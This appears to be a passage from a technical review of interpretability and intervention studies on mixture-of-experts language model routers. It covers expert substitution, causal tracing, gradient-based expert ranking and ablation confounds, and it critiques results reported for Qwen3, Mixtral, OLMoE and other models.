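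The router's choices on fragile tokens improved less than the benchmark results suggest. On text written by the original model, the retrained router made the best choice on 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6% but still below chance. The average probability of those tokens fell from 37.5% to 35.0%, although Yoon and colleagues recalculated the token groups, which changed them slightly.

Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Dormant Experts*, change the selections without any training. They measure how much the loss rises when they remove an expert and share its gate weight among the others. They average this increase over difficult tokens and give experts with a large average a small bonus during selection. They also activate more experts in some layers and fewer in others, keeping the total the same. Average scores on tests of factual accuracy rose from 48.0 to 50.0 in Qwen3-30B-A3B,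 from 38.1 to 43.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 33.6 to 35.5 in gpt-oss-20b.

Hu and colleagues interpret this as activating "dormant" experts that contain the needed knowledge but that the router doesn't select. However, they measure an expert's importance only on tokens where it already ran. They are extrapolating when they infer that it would have helped on tokens where it didn't run, and the benchmark scores test that inference only in aggregate. Most of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's gain comes from two measures on a single benchmark, TruthfulQA.

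### Restoring one expert after corrupting the prompt

Forced changes can also show which experts support a particular answer. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* uses prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measures the logit difference between the true answer, "Virginia", and a false one, "Milan". It adds random noise to the subject's token embeddings to impair the model's recall, then restores parts of the original computation and measures how much of the logit difference returns.

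Let $c_e$ be expert $e$'s weighted contribution at the last token, which is zero if the expert didn't run. The restoring vector is

$$\delta_e = c_e(\text{clean}) - c_e(\text{noisy})$$

and the method adds it to the layer's output in the noisy run. The noise often changes the selection, and this formula still gives a value when it does. If an expert ran only on the clean prompt, the formula adds its whole contribution. If it ran only on the noisy one, the formula subtracts that contribution.

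But restoring one expert doesn't reverse an expert switch. Suppose experts 1 and 2 run on the clean prompt and experts 1 and 3 run on the noisy one. Restoring expert 2 leaves expert 3 in place, so the layer behaves as if three experts had run, even though the router selects only two. Reversing the switch requires restoring both 2 and 3 to their clean-prompt states. Such switches are common. In Mixtral, the noise changed the selected pair in 70 of 128 test cases at the layer the paper examined.

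In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the whole mixture at layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90 on average across 128 test cases. Restoring only expert 69 raised it by 0.46, while restoring other active experts in the same layer had an average effect close to zero. Using the restoring vector from a different fact had almost no effect, so expert 69 contributes something specific to each fact. The noise had lowered the logit difference by about 5.7, so restoring expert 69 reversed only a small part of the drop, and it never made the true answer the model's top prediction.

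In Mixtral, by contrast, the expert chosen in advance for testing at layer 19 recovered only 0.10, less than the other expert in the pair. Restoring both experts recovered 0.46, about 0.30 more than restoring random pairs. So a layer can matter even when no single expert accounts for its effect. Restoring every expert that ran in either run should match restoring the whole layer, but the paper reports 0.49 for one and 0.46 for the other, so differences of a few hundredths may be numerical error.

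### Ranking experts that have already run

Gradients do fairly well at a narrower task, which is ranking the experts that the router has already selected. Li (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, kept the eight experts that OLMoE selected, along with the sum of their gate weights, and changed only how that sum was divided. The main test gave the whole sum to one expert at a time and measured the change in loss over the rest of the text. (This Li worked alone and is not the lead author of either of the two earlier papers by Li and colleagues.)

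Let $y$ be the mixture of routed experts that the layer originally produced, $M$ the sum of the gate weights and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. The estimated improvement from giving everything to expert $j$ is

$$\hat{G}_j = -\,g\cdot(M E_j - y)$$

Li ranked the eight experts by this estimate and by the measured improvement. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.595 over 256 tokens. When Li ranked the experts by router score instead of the estimate, it averaged 0.030 over 128 tokens. The gradient identified the best expert 50.4% of the time, while the router's top expert was the best 12.5% of the time in the same comparison, which is the chance rate for eight experts.

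This is consistent with the selection having zero gradient. Li's test moves gate weight among experts that are running, and no expert enters or leaves the layer. Because gate weights are continuous, the layer's output changes without jumps. In the four-expert example, giving all the weight to expert 2 would raise the layer's contribution from 1.27 to 2. The formula predicts this 0.73 rise exactly, since nothing comes after the layer.

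The formula can't rank expert 3 because it needs that expert's output, $E_3$, and expert 3 never ran. If someone ran expert 3 separately, the same formula would predict a change of 1.27 to −3, which is also correct in this example. Li doesn't test whether the gradient ranks unselected experts well once their outputs are available.

The estimate is less accurate in the real model, where later layers respond to the change. Giving all the weight to one expert is a large change, so the straight-line approximation may fail, and later routers may select different experts. Li doesn't separate these sources of error. Choosing the expert with the best estimate captured 53% of the improvement available from always choosing the best expert.

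The test behind the router's correlation of 0.030 measures how useful each expert is alone, but the router's weights are for a sum of the experts' outputs. Two experts could each do harm alone and still be useful together, so the low correlation doesn't show that the router weights the combination badly.

### Why the router passed over a better selection

Finding a better selection doesn't explain why the router didn't choose it. Yoon and colleagues argue that routers make mistakes because training never compares the experts that ran with those that didn't. This explains why mistakes are likely, but not what led to a particular one. To find that out, we would have to attribute the selection margin to earlier parts of the model.

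The router may also have lacked the information needed to make the best selection. The tests by Yoon and colleagues and by Li use the text that actually followed, which isn't available to the router. If two prompts produce almost the same residual stream but continue differently, the best selection for one may be wrong for the other, and no router that takes only that stream as input could choose correctly for both.

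Some of Li's other results suggest that this is a real limitation. Li trained several models to predict the gradient's ranking from information available when the layer runs, and they did little better than chance. Li then trained a small network, using the ordinary prediction loss, to redistribute the weights after the selected experts had run. At OLMoE's last layer, this reduced the loss on Wikipedia text by 0.15. When Li hid the experts' outputs from the network, the improvement shrank to 0.01. Much of the useful information seems to be in those outputs, which don't exist yet when the router makes its choice. But hiding an input from a network trained to use it is a crude test, and a network trained without the outputs might do better.

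### Different selections can give identical outputs

Two selections of experts can differ even when the measured effect of swapping them is zero. In reinforcement learning, where one system generates text and another trains on it, the two systems can select different experts for the same token. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Router Drift Control* that token probabilities alone can't reveal this.

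Suppose two selections differ by one expert. If the experts they share have the same gate weights in both, and the two remaining experts have equal weights and produce identical outputs on this input, the layer adds the same vector in both cases. If the rest of the computation is also the same, every token probability is the same.

The replacement's effect on the answer would then correctly be measured as zero. But something would still have led the router to choose one expert over the other, and the two might behave very differently on another token. Training would also affect them differently, since only the expert that runs gets a direct gradient from this token.

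Exact equality must be rare in a real model, but approximate equality is probably much more common, and rounding in low-precision arithmetic can erase a small difference.

Sometimes an intervention has no effect because it didn't change which experts were selected. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained small models with 1,024 very simple experts per layer. Blocking one expert associated with place names reduced the probability of geographic words by 23%, while blocking a random expert had no effect. But a random expert among 1,024 would rarely have run anyway. Blocking another expert that did run would be a better control, like the comparison with other active experts in the causal-tracing study.

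### Experts on unfamiliar inputs

An expert learns only from the tokens that the router sends to it. If a test substitutes it for the expert the router chose, it may process a very different token poorly and produce an output that later layers never learned to handle. A large drop in performance could then mean that the substitute was unsuited to the token, not that the original expert was especially important.

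*Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* shows how much predictions can worsen when the selections change throughout a model, using three ablation tests that all kept eight experts active. Keeping the router's choices but discarding its weights raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 50%. Sampling experts in proportion to the router's probabilities raised it by 310%, and choosing them uniformly at random raised it by 1,667%.

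Random routing hurt performance much less in Hu and colleagues' control, where Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on school mathematics problems fell only from 86.4 to 75.2. Perplexity and test scores are hard to compare, but a model that used random experts in every layer would probably do far worse, so their random choices may have come from a narrower set.

Yoon and colleagues reduce the problem by drawing only from the 32 highest-scoring experts and changing one layer at a time. They leave open whether improvements at separate layers would add up. Combining changes across layers could give later experts less familiar inputs, because each forced selection also changes the residual stream.

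Unfamiliar inputs are more likely to explain harm than improvement, since a malfunctioning expert would rarely make the right token more likely. But with 32 attempts per token, one such improvement is enough to count as the best selection. Researchers could check for this by comparing the forced input with the tokens the router normally sends to the substitute expert, and testing whether the apparent improvements remain when the two are similar.
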